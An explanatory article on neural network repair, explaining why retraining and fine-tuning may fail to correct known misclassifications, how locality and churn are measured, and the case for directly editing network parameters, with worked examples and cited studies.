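# Why retraining may not fix a neural network's misclassifications, and the case for correcting its parameters directly

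## What it means to repair a misclassification

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its answers depend on many adjustable values, called parameters, that training sets using labelled examples. A misclassification is an input that the trained network assigns to the wrong class. Neural network repair is the study of how to correct known misclassifications in an existing network, ideally without changing its other answers. The usual remedy is to add the misclassified inputs to the training data and train again. Other methods compute a change to the parameters directly.

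In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) took SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, and removed all of its outputs except those for nine classes, which left 18 layers and 727,626 adjustable values. The network correctly classified 93.6% of about 500 photographs of those classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, but only 18.6% of 752 unusual photographs of the same classes. Random guessing would score about 11%. They give the example of a picture of a fox squirrel that a network labels a sea lion with 99% confidence. The owner of such a network wants it to classify the unusual photographs correctly without changing its behaviour on anything else.

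The photographs were chosen to be hard for neural networks. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, discarded every one that another standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly in any of ten crops, and picked out the visually clear ones by hand. (The sea lion was ResNet-50's answer.) They estimated that people classify about 90% of these correctly. Much larger networks now classify most of them correctly too. The biggest image encoder in *Perception Encoder* (2025), with 1.9 billion parameters, gets 92.6% right. That does little to help someone whose product runs a network some 2,600 times smaller, and even the large encoder misclassifies the other 7.4%.

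An apparent misclassification can also be a mistake in the label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) uses one annotator's blind relabelling to estimate that about 10% of the labels in this photograph collection are wrong, with a 95% interval of 5 to 16%. In ImageNet's own validation set, the figure is 11.1% overall and 61% among the images that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers in the study get "wrong". If the 10% rate holds for the nine classes, about 75 of the 752 photographs have a wrong label, and a correction that fits them perfectly will introduce about 75 new errors, so the labels need checking before any repair.

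### From pixels to a class

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function, the activation function. The weights make up nearly all of the network's adjustable values, or parameters. In a ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit), the activation function keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.5 and −2 and receives the numbers 3 and 1. Its sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it outputs 0. If the second number drops to 0.5, the sum is 0.5 and so is the output. For a whole layer, with $v^{(i-1)}$ as the list of incoming numbers, $W^{(i)}$ as the table of weights and $\sigma$ as the activation function,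 the rule is

$$v^{(i)} = \sigma\left(W^{(i)} v^{(i-1)}\right).$$

The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the values they produce are hidden features. Nobody assigns meanings to these features in advance, but training often makes some of them respond to something recognisable, such as a texture or a type of background. These learned responses are one source of errors. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that classifiers associate snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, presumably because each pair often appears together in the training pictures.

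The last layer combines the final hidden features into one score per class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax formula, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, which the network reports as its confidence. When all but two classes have negligible probability, 99% confidence corresponds to a lead of about 4.6 between the top two logits, since $e^{4.6}$ is about 99. To correct the squirrel's classification, a change to the weights has to raise the squirrel logit or lower the sea lion logit enough to overcome this lead. A squirrel logit that is ahead by 0.01 is enough for a correct classification, although a slightly different photograph of the same animal might still be misclassified.

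Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called a loss. The usual one for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$ for an example whose correct class is $y$, averaged over the examples. A squirrel that the network gives a 1% chance of being a squirrel contributes a loss of 4.6. At 50% the contribution is 0.7, and at 99% it is 0.01. For every weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. A gradient step shifts each weight against its rate:

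$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the loss and the learning rate $\alpha$ is a small constant that the engineer picks. Training consists of a great many such steps, each usually computed on a small random batch of examples.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and direct edits

Retraining means training the network again on its original data plus new examples, either from scratch or from the existing weights. Fine-tuning continues gradient training of the existing network on a smaller, newer dataset, which may contain little more than the misclassified examples. A direct edit changes chosen weights without a general training run. A solver can compute the change, a search procedure can find it, or a person or a language model can write it, as a language model does in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026).

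An organisation can use both full retraining and repair. *RepTran* (2026) treats them as complementary, with full retraining for overall improvement when time and data allow, and repair for more controlled improvements when they do not.

Many published methods fall between fine-tuning all 727,626 parameters and solving for three of them. PRoViT, a method for the image networks known as vision transformers, changes only the final layer and has three variants. The first solves a system of linear inequalities for the new weights. The second fine-tunes the layer until it classifies every listed input correctly. The third runs one pass of fine-tuning, then solves linear inequalities to correct the remaining errors. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 methods. One of them, I-REPAIR, is harder to place because it uses gradients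 to find the weights that affect the failures more than they affect correct answers, then adjusts only those weights with ordinary gradient steps.

From here on, a correction counts as a direct edit if it finds the new values without gradient training, or if it first selects weights for their part in the error and changes only those. I-REPAIR is therefore a direct edit. PRoViT's purely fine-tuned variant is fine-tuning, because it adjusts the final layer whatever the error, while the two variants that use a solver end with a direct edit. This division roughly matches that of You and colleagues, whose "model-level" methods mostly retrain or fine-tune on augmented or specially selected data, and whose "layer-level" and "neuron-level" methods target particular parts of the network. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) adds a category for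 patching, which attaches auxiliary components to the network. Patching closely resembles a direct edit when a solver computes the attached component for the specific errors being corrected.

### Four demands on a correction

Sotoudeh and Thakur set four requirements for a repair method. They define these in terms of a faulty network $N$, a set $X$ of inputs that it gets wrong, and a repaired network $N'$. The repair set contains the inputs that a correction has to fix, along with their correct outputs. In practice it may also include inputs that $N$ already gets right, so that the correction preserves those outputs.

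Efficacy is the share of the repair set that $N'$ classifies correctly. If the corrected network gets 190 of the 200 photographs in a repair set right, its efficacy is 95%. Sotoudeh and Thakur require 100% and do not consider a method that falls short to be a repair.

Generalisation is the gain in accuracy on inputs that resemble the repair set but were not in it. An owner who supplies 200 pictures of squirrels on rocks presumably wants the network to classify new pictures of squirrels on rocks correctly too. Measuring this requires a second set of inputs that share the cause of the error, and such a set does not always exist. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not build one for the 752 photographs, which have nothing in common except being difficult. They could build one for handwritten digits under artificial fog, since any other foggy digits would serve.

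Locality is the degree to which answers on unrelated inputs stay unchanged. Efficiency concerns the time and memory the correction takes. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) had earlier set out similar requirements in *Editable Neural Networks*: reliability, locality and efficiency, with reliability in place of efficacy. They don't include generalisation in their formal requirements, though they plainly care about it.

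Locality has several measures in common use, and they can give quite different impressions of the same correction. Take an invented case. A network classifies 500 unrelated test images before and after a correction, with these results:

| Before | After | Images |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 433 |
| right | wrong | 35 |
| wrong | right | 10 |
| wrong | the same wrong class | 17 |
| wrong | a different wrong class | 5 |

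Drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs. The network classified 468 images correctly before the correction (93.6%) and 443 after it (88.6%), so the drawdown is 5 percentage points. A negative drawdown means accuracy rose.

A negative flip is an input that the network classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that flip this way, here 35 out of 500, or 7%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the measure because an average hides such losses. Its example is photo software whose new version makes mistakes on old pictures that the previous version got right. In the invented case, the ten newly correct images offset ten of the 35 losses, so the drawdown is smaller than the negative flip rate. If the correction had fixed 35 other images, the drawdown would be zero, but the negative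 flip rate would still be 7%.

Some researchers measure locality as agreement with the original network. *ROSE* (2026) and *KLOD* (2026), both on editing language models, compute the share of unrelated prompts, or of the words in the answers, on which the edited model's prediction matches the original's, whether or not it is correct. The invented correction scores 90% on this measure, since 50 of the 500 answers changed. Each of the ten improvements lowers the score as much as each of the 35 losses, so agreement is a poor guide to whether the network has got worse. It is a sensible measure when nobody has labels for the unrelated inputs, or when other software relies on the network's exact behaviour.

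You et al. also report a repair rate, which, unlike efficacy, concerns errors on fresh test inputs. In the invented case it is 10 out of 32, or 31%. Their printed formula divides by all test inputs, but the divisor must be the number of errors before repair, because one method reaches 27% on a digit classifier that was wrong only 2.1% of the time before repair.

### Why the demands conflict

Each demand is easy to meet alone. Leaving the network unchanged, for example, gives perfect locality but corrects nothing. A table of exceptions stores each troublesome input with its correct answer, and replaces the network's output whenever that exact input appears. It has perfect efficacy and locality and needs almost no computation, but its generalisation is zero. Sinitsin and colleagues point out that such a table fails on a different viewpoint of the same object, and if it compares images pixel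 by pixel, one altered pixel is enough to prevent a match. The table is therefore useless for a camera that never takes the same picture twice. At the other extreme, a network that answers "fox squirrel" to everything will classify every fox squirrel correctly, including those in new photographs, but will misclassify every sea lion.

A useful correction has to extend beyond the listed inputs, but only so far, and the repair set alone does not determine how far. For this reason, *BalancEdit* (2025), a method for models that handle both images and text, adjusts the scope of influence of each edit. It corrects every target input in its tests, but on the harder of its two datasets it gives up some generality across images to protect unrelated answers. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of two generality scores and a locality score, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so a table of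 exceptions that corrects only the listed inputs would score zero.

In most architectures, as Sinitsin and colleagues note, a prediction for a single input depends on all of the parameters. This makes it difficult to correct one answer without changing others, because the weights that produce the wrong answer also help to produce many right ones. The researchers measured the effect on an 18-layer network with a test error of 6.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of 1,000 separate trials, they assigned a random class to one test image and applied gradient steps until the network gave that answer, which usually took three or four steps. Each trial changed the error on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. Since most of the random classes were wrong, these edits probably did more damage than true corrections would. The damage also depended heavily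 on which part of the network was changed. Steps confined to the first of the network's four main blocks changed the error by 18.3 points, and steps confined to the third changed it by 5.3. With a different rule for scaling the steps, the figure for the third block fell to 1.77.

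## Why training on an error does not guarantee its correction

When Sinitsin and colleagues took gradient steps on one image alone, three or four steps usually changed the class the network assigned to it. In retraining, the same image is one example among thousands, and each step lowers the average loss over all of them, so the average can reach its minimum while the network still misclassifies that image.

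### The pull of a single example

The loss is an average over the training examples, so its gradient is the average of their individual gradients. With cross-entropy, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct class and $p_k$ otherwise, where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. Suppose the network classifies the fox squirrel as a sea lion with probability 0.99 and as a fox squirrel with probability 0.01. The example then pulls the squirrel logit up and the sea lion logit down, each with a strength of 0.99. Averaging over 10,000 examples divides both pulls by 10,000. The pull on the squirrel logit also weakens as the squirrel's probability rises, to 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at 0.99.

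An example therefore influences the weights in proportion to its share of the data and its current error. If the other 9,999 examples have an average error of 0.01 but all change the same weights in the opposite direction, their combined effect is about 100 times the squirrel's.

Whether they do oppose it depends on the hidden features. The gradient on a last-layer weight is the pull on the logit multiplied by the feature that the weight acts on, so two inputs with the same features and different labels pull the same weights in opposite directions. Consider an extreme case, in which 100 training inputs look identical to the last layer. Ninety-nine have the label A and one has the label B. The last layer has to give all of them the same probability $p$ of being A, and the total loss is

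$$-99 \log p - \log(1-p).$$

The loss is smallest where $99/p = 1/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.99$. At that point, each of the 99 A examples pulls towards A with a strength of 0.01 and the B example pulls towards B with a strength of 0.99, so the two sides cancel. Further training of this layer has no effect, and the network still assigns the B example to A with 99% confidence.

An engineer might add copies of the B example or, equivalently, multiply its loss by some factor. With $c$ copies, the minimum moves to $p = 99/(99+c)$.

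| Copies of the B example | Probability of A | Misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | the B example |
| 10 | 90.8% | the B example |
| 50 | 66.4% | the B example |
| 99 | 50% | a tie |
| 100 | 49.7% | the 99 A examples |

The network misclassifies the B input until $c$ exceeds 99, and then it misclassifies the other 99 inputs instead. No setting of the last layer's weights lets it classify all 100 correctly, so editing that layer directly would fail too. A correction has to change an earlier layer, so that the B input reaches the last layer with features that differ from those of the other 99.

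Training the whole network can do this, because the gradient also reaches the earlier layers. But a small difference in the features may take a very long time to have any effect. Suppose one extra feature has the value 0.1 for the B input and 0 for the other 99, and the last layer starts from the balance at 99%. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all 100 inputs in every step, the layer needs about 660,000 steps to classify the B input correctly. If the feature had the value 1, it would need about 6,000. The number of steps is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, because the feature's value scales both the gradient on its weight and that weight's effect on the score.

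Shortcuts, such as the link between feeders and hummingbirds that Hendrycks and colleagues observed, produce a milder version of this conflict. For example, a network might classify a photograph of a squirrel raiding a feeder as a hummingbird. Training on that photograph pushes down the weight that links feeders to hummingbirds, while training on every hummingbird photograph that depends on the feeder pushes it up. Training can still correct the error by using another feature that distinguishes the picture, such as the squirrel's tail or an oddly shaped leaf in the corner. Either feature can reduce the loss on this picture by the same amount, but if the network relies on the leaf, it will misclassify the next squirrel at a feeder.

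### What fine-tuning usually achieves

Large networks have so many parameters that they can usually distinguish any two inputs. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs after reversing the labels of 5% of the training images. The network could still fit the whole training set, including the reversed labels. Since it could learn several hundred arbitrary answers, an owner who fine-tunes a large network on 200 images of squirrels has good reason to expect it to eventually classify all 200 correctly. Fine-tuning often reaches an efficacy of 100%, which the owner can check by running the listed inputs through the network afterwards.

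The owner doesn't know before the run whether it will succeed, how long it will take or which settings it needs. Success on the listed inputs also gives no assurance about similar ones. (Damage to unrelated predictions is a further problem.)

Byrd and Lipton mainly tested importance weighting, which multiplies the losses of some examples by a chosen factor. This is the obvious way to make an error count for more in training. They trained networks on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes through the data, varying the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. They counted how often each network predicted "dog" on test images, on images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and on random noise.

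Early in training, the weights strongly affected these counts. By the end, networks trained with very different weights made similar predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the class of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting values agreed 78% of the time, so the choice of weighting mattered no more than the random start.

The mathematics of cross-entropy explains why the effect fades. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct logit over the other one. When the lead is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a factor $c$ gives

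$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log c)}.$$

A factor of 256 therefore equals subtracting 5.5 from the lead. This matters a lot when leads are around 3. But once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights, which makes all the leads grow. Subtracting 5.5 makes little difference when leads are in the hundreds. In linear classifiers, the boundary between the classes provably approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples on each side. That boundary depends only on where the examples are, so counting some more heavily doesn't change it. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that something similar happens in ordinary deep networks.

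For the 100 identical inputs, by contrast, the weighting matters however long training lasts, because the last layer cannot fit both labels and the weighting determines which one it fits. When the network can fit every example, the up-weighted example ends up correct, but it would with its normal weight too. In the long run, the extra weight has little effect on how the network classifies nearby inputs.

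Byrd and Lipton also found exceptions. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, preserved some of the effect, presumably because it stops the leads from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training, also preserved some of it, though they could not establish why. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. An engineer who up-weights an error is therefore relying on the strength of a penalty that somebody probably chose for other reasons.

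Later work qualifies this finding. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explain the fading by the tendency of gradient descent to favour wide margins between classes, and also analyse how weighting affects generalisation. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect generalisation in real training runs, which stop after a finite number of steps, through the margin and through the balance between the original data and the data on which the network will be used. In Byrd and Lipton's own experiment with BERT, a language model, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Up-weighting can therefore make a real difference in a short fine-tuning run, but how much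 difference it makes depends on when the run stops.

### Learning rates and failed runs

The learning rate matters as much as the stopping time. Take a single weight $w$ whose loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$, where $k$ measures how sharply the loss curves. A gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \alpha k$. If $\alpha k$ is 0.001, the weight needs about 700 steps to get halfway to zero, its best value. If $\alpha k$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weight never settles. A network has many weights with very different curvatures, so a learning rate low enough for the most sharply curved direction may make progress far too slow in the direction that would correct the error.

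Lv, Wang and colleagues measured this sensitivity in a setting with a demanding definition of success. Their study, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), concerns controllers, which choose actions and don't classify anything. A controller of this kind steers a simulated system such as a pendulum, and a second network supplies a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that proves the system safe. The function has to be zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. It also has to satisfy

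$$B(x_{t+1}) \le \lambda B(x_t)$$

at every step from a state $x_t$ outside the unsafe region, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If $B$ starts at or below zero, it can then never become positive, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

A new obstacle makes more states unsafe and can invalidate the certificate. The study added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems, which gave 20 configurations. For each configuration, it retrained the controller and certificate from scratch 20 times at each of three learning rates, with a limit of 7,200 seconds for training and formal verification together. At learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, all 800 runs timed out. At $10^{-5}$, retraining produced a verified result only for the first obstacle in each system except the pendulum, after 1,331 to 1,729 seconds on average. It failed in the other 17 configurations.

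These failures don't show that the problems had no solution. Localised repair, the method that Lv and colleagues propose, restored a verified guarantee in all 20 configurations. It leaves the original controller and certificate in place almost everywhere and changes them only inside a box around the new obstacle. It begins by keeping the controller fixed and solving for new last-layer weights $w$ in the certificate network. The safety conditions become a list of linear inequalities, $Aw \le -b$, and a solver computes

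$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad Aw \le -b + \xi, \quad \xi \ge 0,$$

with a limit on the total size of the weights. Each $\xi_i$ is the amount by which one inequality falls short. If the minimum is zero, the solver has found weights that satisfy every condition. If it is positive, no last-layer weights within the limit do so.

A training run that times out doesn't show whether the problem has a solution, because the cause might be a bad learning rate, an unlucky start, too little time or a problem that has no solution. The solver's answer is also limited, because it applies only to the last layer with everything else held fixed. Changing the last layer alone was enough in 15 of the 20 configurations. In three others, the method also had to adjust the controller with gradient steps, and in the remaining two it retrained both networks inside the box.

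Retraining thus solved two of the hardest cases once the researchers confined it to a small region. The comparison also set a demanding test for global retraining, which had to start from scratch and pass formal verification everywhere, a much harder task than fine-tuning a classifier on 200 photographs. In the three configurations where global retraining succeeded, localised repair was 17.3 times as fast on average, with individual ratios ranging from about 3 to 26. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

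### Inputs between the samples

Checking a finite list of inputs, however long, proves nothing about the inputs between them unless something limits how fast the network's output can change. Imagine a network with a single input number $x$ that gives the right class at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Three ReLU units can add the following term to the score of a wrong class:

$$1000\left[\max(0, x-0.4) - 2\max(0, x-0.5) + \max(0, x-0.6)\right].$$

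The term is zero everywhere outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, including at both of the checked inputs. At $x = 0.5$ it equals 100, which is enough to change the answer. A training set that contains only 0 and 1 has the same loss with or without this spike. Ordinary training may not tend to create such spikes, but it doesn't guarantee against them, and fine-tuning has added errors to a network for aircraft collision avoidance.

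Lv and colleagues needed their conditions to hold at every state in a region, so they had to deal with this gap explicitly. Suppose a condition has the form $g(x) \le 0$, where $g$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and every point in the region lies within a distance $\eta$ of some checked point. If $g \le -K\eta$ at all the checked points, then $g \le 0$ throughout the region, because $g$ can rise by at most $K\eta$ over a distance of $\eta$. For a classifier, $g$ could be the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the right one. The right class would then need a lead of at least $K\eta$ at every checked point, which is a stricter requirement than a correct answer there.

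This is impractical for photographs because there are too many points to check. A finer grid reduces the required lead but has more points, and their number grows exponentially with the number of input values. The mountain car, one of the four simulated systems, has only two input values, position and velocity, so a grid with ten levels for each has 100 points. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a grid with ten levels for each would have $10^{150{,}528}$ points.

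### Retraining against known attacks in Go

Go programs provide an unusually thorough test of whether retraining on examples of an error corrects similar errors. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source program, normally plays far better than people. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats KataGo with a simple trick, the cyclic attack. KataGo ends up with a ring-shaped group of stones around some of the attacker's, wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and loses it. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it.

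In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on some games that started from positions in which the attack was under way. These made up 0.08% of its training games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that attacker further against the corrected program, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. Its win rate rose to 92%, with only a slight variation on the old strategy. The attacks generally became less effective as KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that one attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

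The team tested two other defences as well. One alternated between training an attacker and retraining the program against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. New attackers beat every version:

| Program | New attack | Visits per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
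|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | cyclic, from a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture them because a rule forbids repeating positions. This error had nothing to do with the examples in the retraining data. The cyclic attacks are stronger evidence, because the program had trained on many examples of that error. In each of the nine rounds, the retrained program quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games, and it could beat the earlier ones too. The next attacker then varied the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside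 it. Tseng and colleagues note that these differences are subtle to people and barely affect how hard the attack is to defend against. The program had learned to handle the rings in its training games, but it could not reliably handle slightly different ones.

A neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers showed the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker that fooled the network in 91.2% of attempts. Retraining cut the success rate to 16.2%, and successful attacks at the original weak point fell from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

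In both studies, an opponent was searching for the remaining errors. The owner of a photo classifier usually has no such opponent, and may never encounter the inputs that an attacker would find. Retraining also gave partial protection. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

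KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026, and its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the change of architecture by itself won't remove the cyclic weakness, although they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

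## How retraining changes other predictions

Retraining a network on some errors also changes other answers, because they share weights. In the overall accuracy, the gains and losses offset each other:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share newly correct} - \text{share newly wrong}.$$

Suppose accuracy on 10,000 test inputs rises from 90.0% to 90.5% after retraining. The new network may have corrected 50 errors and introduced none, or corrected 350 and introduced 300. At the extreme, it could have corrected all 1,000 of the old errors and introduced 950 new ones. Telling these cases apart requires comparing both networks' answers with the correct label for each input.

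In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) made this comparison for successive versions of open language models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5. Yet it gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, so it must have corrected about 428 others. Those 365 questions are 12.2% of the full set, and 29.3% of the ones Qwen2.5 got right, which is the figure Sheng and Lu report. Qwen2.5 probably got some of the 365 right by luck, since it answered fewer than half of all the questions correctly and both models had to choose an option without reasoning first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that are easy for both models, Qwen3 got only 31 wrong of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had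 answered correctly.

The share of inputs on which two models disagree is called churn. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) gives a two-class example in which accuracy rises from 90% to 91% and churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every changed answer is an improvement, and an engineer can show that the new model is better by labeling ten of them. At 19%, only 10 in 19 changes are improvements, and the engineer has to label almost 1,000.

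Ordinary training minimises only the average loss, so it does not favour updates with low churn. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also keep a prediction correct but make it easier for an attacker to change.

### Differences between training runs

Training from scratch starts with random weights and processes the training examples in random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed. Runs with different seeds produce networks with different weights, which fit the training data about equally well but classify some other inputs differently.

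Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the images. When the team trained the smaller ResNet-18 twice, the second network was only 0.05 percentage points less accurate than the first, but predictions changed from right to wrong on 6.44% of the images and from wrong to right on 6.39%. That is about 3,200 images in each direction, without any new data.

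In that experiment, the first ResNet-18 misclassified 30.24% of the images, and the second run corrected about a fifth of those errors by chance. So if an owner retrains from scratch with new examples and 20% of the old errors disappear, the owner can't credit the new examples. A second run on the old data alone would show how many errors disappear without them.

Starting from a pretrained network reduces the randomness but does not remove it. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, pairs of runs agreed on 98.1% of the answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they agreed on 94.8%, with an average accuracy of 85.1%. Because each question has only two possible answers, one run must be right whenever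 two disagree, so replacing one run with another would turn about 2.6% of the answers from right to wrong on average. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, runs agreed on 67.6% of the answers, and a replacement would turn about 16% from right to wrong.

Longer training does not seem to reduce the variation between runs. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports similar variation for runs of between 50 and 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10. Choosing the seed with the best test score also achieves little. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), runs differ in accuracy on a finite test set mainly because the set is a small sample. They are almost equally accurate over the whole distribution of inputs, although BERT-large is an exception. Networks with equal accuracy can still fail on different inputs.

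Variation in the training data adds to the effect of the seed. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on nine chemistry and materials datasets. They drew each training set at random, with replacement, from the same pool, so any two sets had about 40% of the pool in common. Depending on the dataset, the accuracies of two such networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, while 8.0 to 21.8% of their predicted classes differed. Resampling changes the data much more than adding 200 photographs to an otherwise identical set, so these figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update.

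Averaging the outputs of several networks makes the result depend less on any one run. In Prastalo and Jablonka's tests, bagging, which trains each network on a different random sample, cut the disagreement by 40 to 54% with five networks and did not lower accuracy, but it took five times the computation. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample with different seeds gave no consistent reduction. Yan and colleagues kept the data fixed and found that averaging 16 ResNet-18 networks with different seeds did help, with a negative flip rate of only 1.70% between two such groups. The averaged networks apparently need to differ in whatever will change at the next update. Another method, which takes less computation, trains two networks together on different samples and penalises them for disagreeing. On a dataset of drug-like molecules, it lowered the share of predicted classes that changed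 from 16.1% to 5.7%.

### How a step on one input affects another

Fine-tuning avoids a random fresh start but still changes other answers, and calculus gives the size of the effect. Let $L_a$ be the loss on an input $a$ that the engineer trains on, and $L_b$ the loss on some other input $b$. One gradient step on $a$ changes the weights by $-\alpha \nabla L_a$. A small change $\Delta w$ in the weights changes the loss on $b$ by about $\nabla L_b \cdot \Delta w$, so

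$$\Delta L_b \approx -\alpha \, \nabla L_a \cdot \nabla L_b.$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. The step on $a$ also improves the answer on $b$ if the sum is positive, and worsens it if the sum is negative. The sum is zero if the two inputs depend on separate weights, which is rare.

Consider again the squirrel at a feeder that a network takes for a hummingbird, with only those two classes and training confined to the last layer. Let $h_a$ be the hidden features of this picture and $h_b$ those of a real hummingbird photograph. Each gradient step on the squirrel changes the gap between the two logits on both pictures, always in the same proportion:

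$$\frac{\text{change in the gap on } b}{\text{change in the gap on } a} = \frac{h_a \cdot h_b}{h_a \cdot h_a}.$$

If the network classifies a photograph of a squirrel as a hummingbird with 99% confidence, retraining has to raise the squirrel logit by 4.6 relative to the hummingbird logit. Suppose the same retraining changes the gap between these logits half as much in a photograph of a hummingbird, because both pictures contain a feeder. By the time the network classifies the squirrel correctly, the hummingbird logit's lead in the other photograph has shrunk by 2.3. The network will now classify any photograph affected this much as a squirrel if it previously classified it as a hummingbird with less than about 91% confidence. Lowering the learning rate does not help, since the network then needs more steps to reach the same total change.

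This loss of earlier abilities is called forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured it question by question in almost 30 cases of further training, using 12 public benchmarks. It subtracted the changes between right and wrong answers that lucky guesses would cause. If each question has four options and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, guessing would, by its formula, account for right-to-wrong changes on 2% of all questions.

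The corrected figures are mostly low to moderate, lower than much of the earlier research on forgetting would suggest. Larger models generally forgot less. Training on a narrow range of material did more damage, and models trained to reason about code forgot a lot while gaining little elsewhere. However, Harmon and colleagues inspected individual answers and found that some of these models put their answers inside Python code or gave a number when the test asked for a letter. These models may still have the knowledge they appeared to forget, but a user who depends on the format still can't use their answers.

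Replay counteracts forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. As the correct class's lead on an old example shrinks, that example's gradient grows and opposes the change. But replay only protects inputs that resemble the replayed ones, and it requires the old data.

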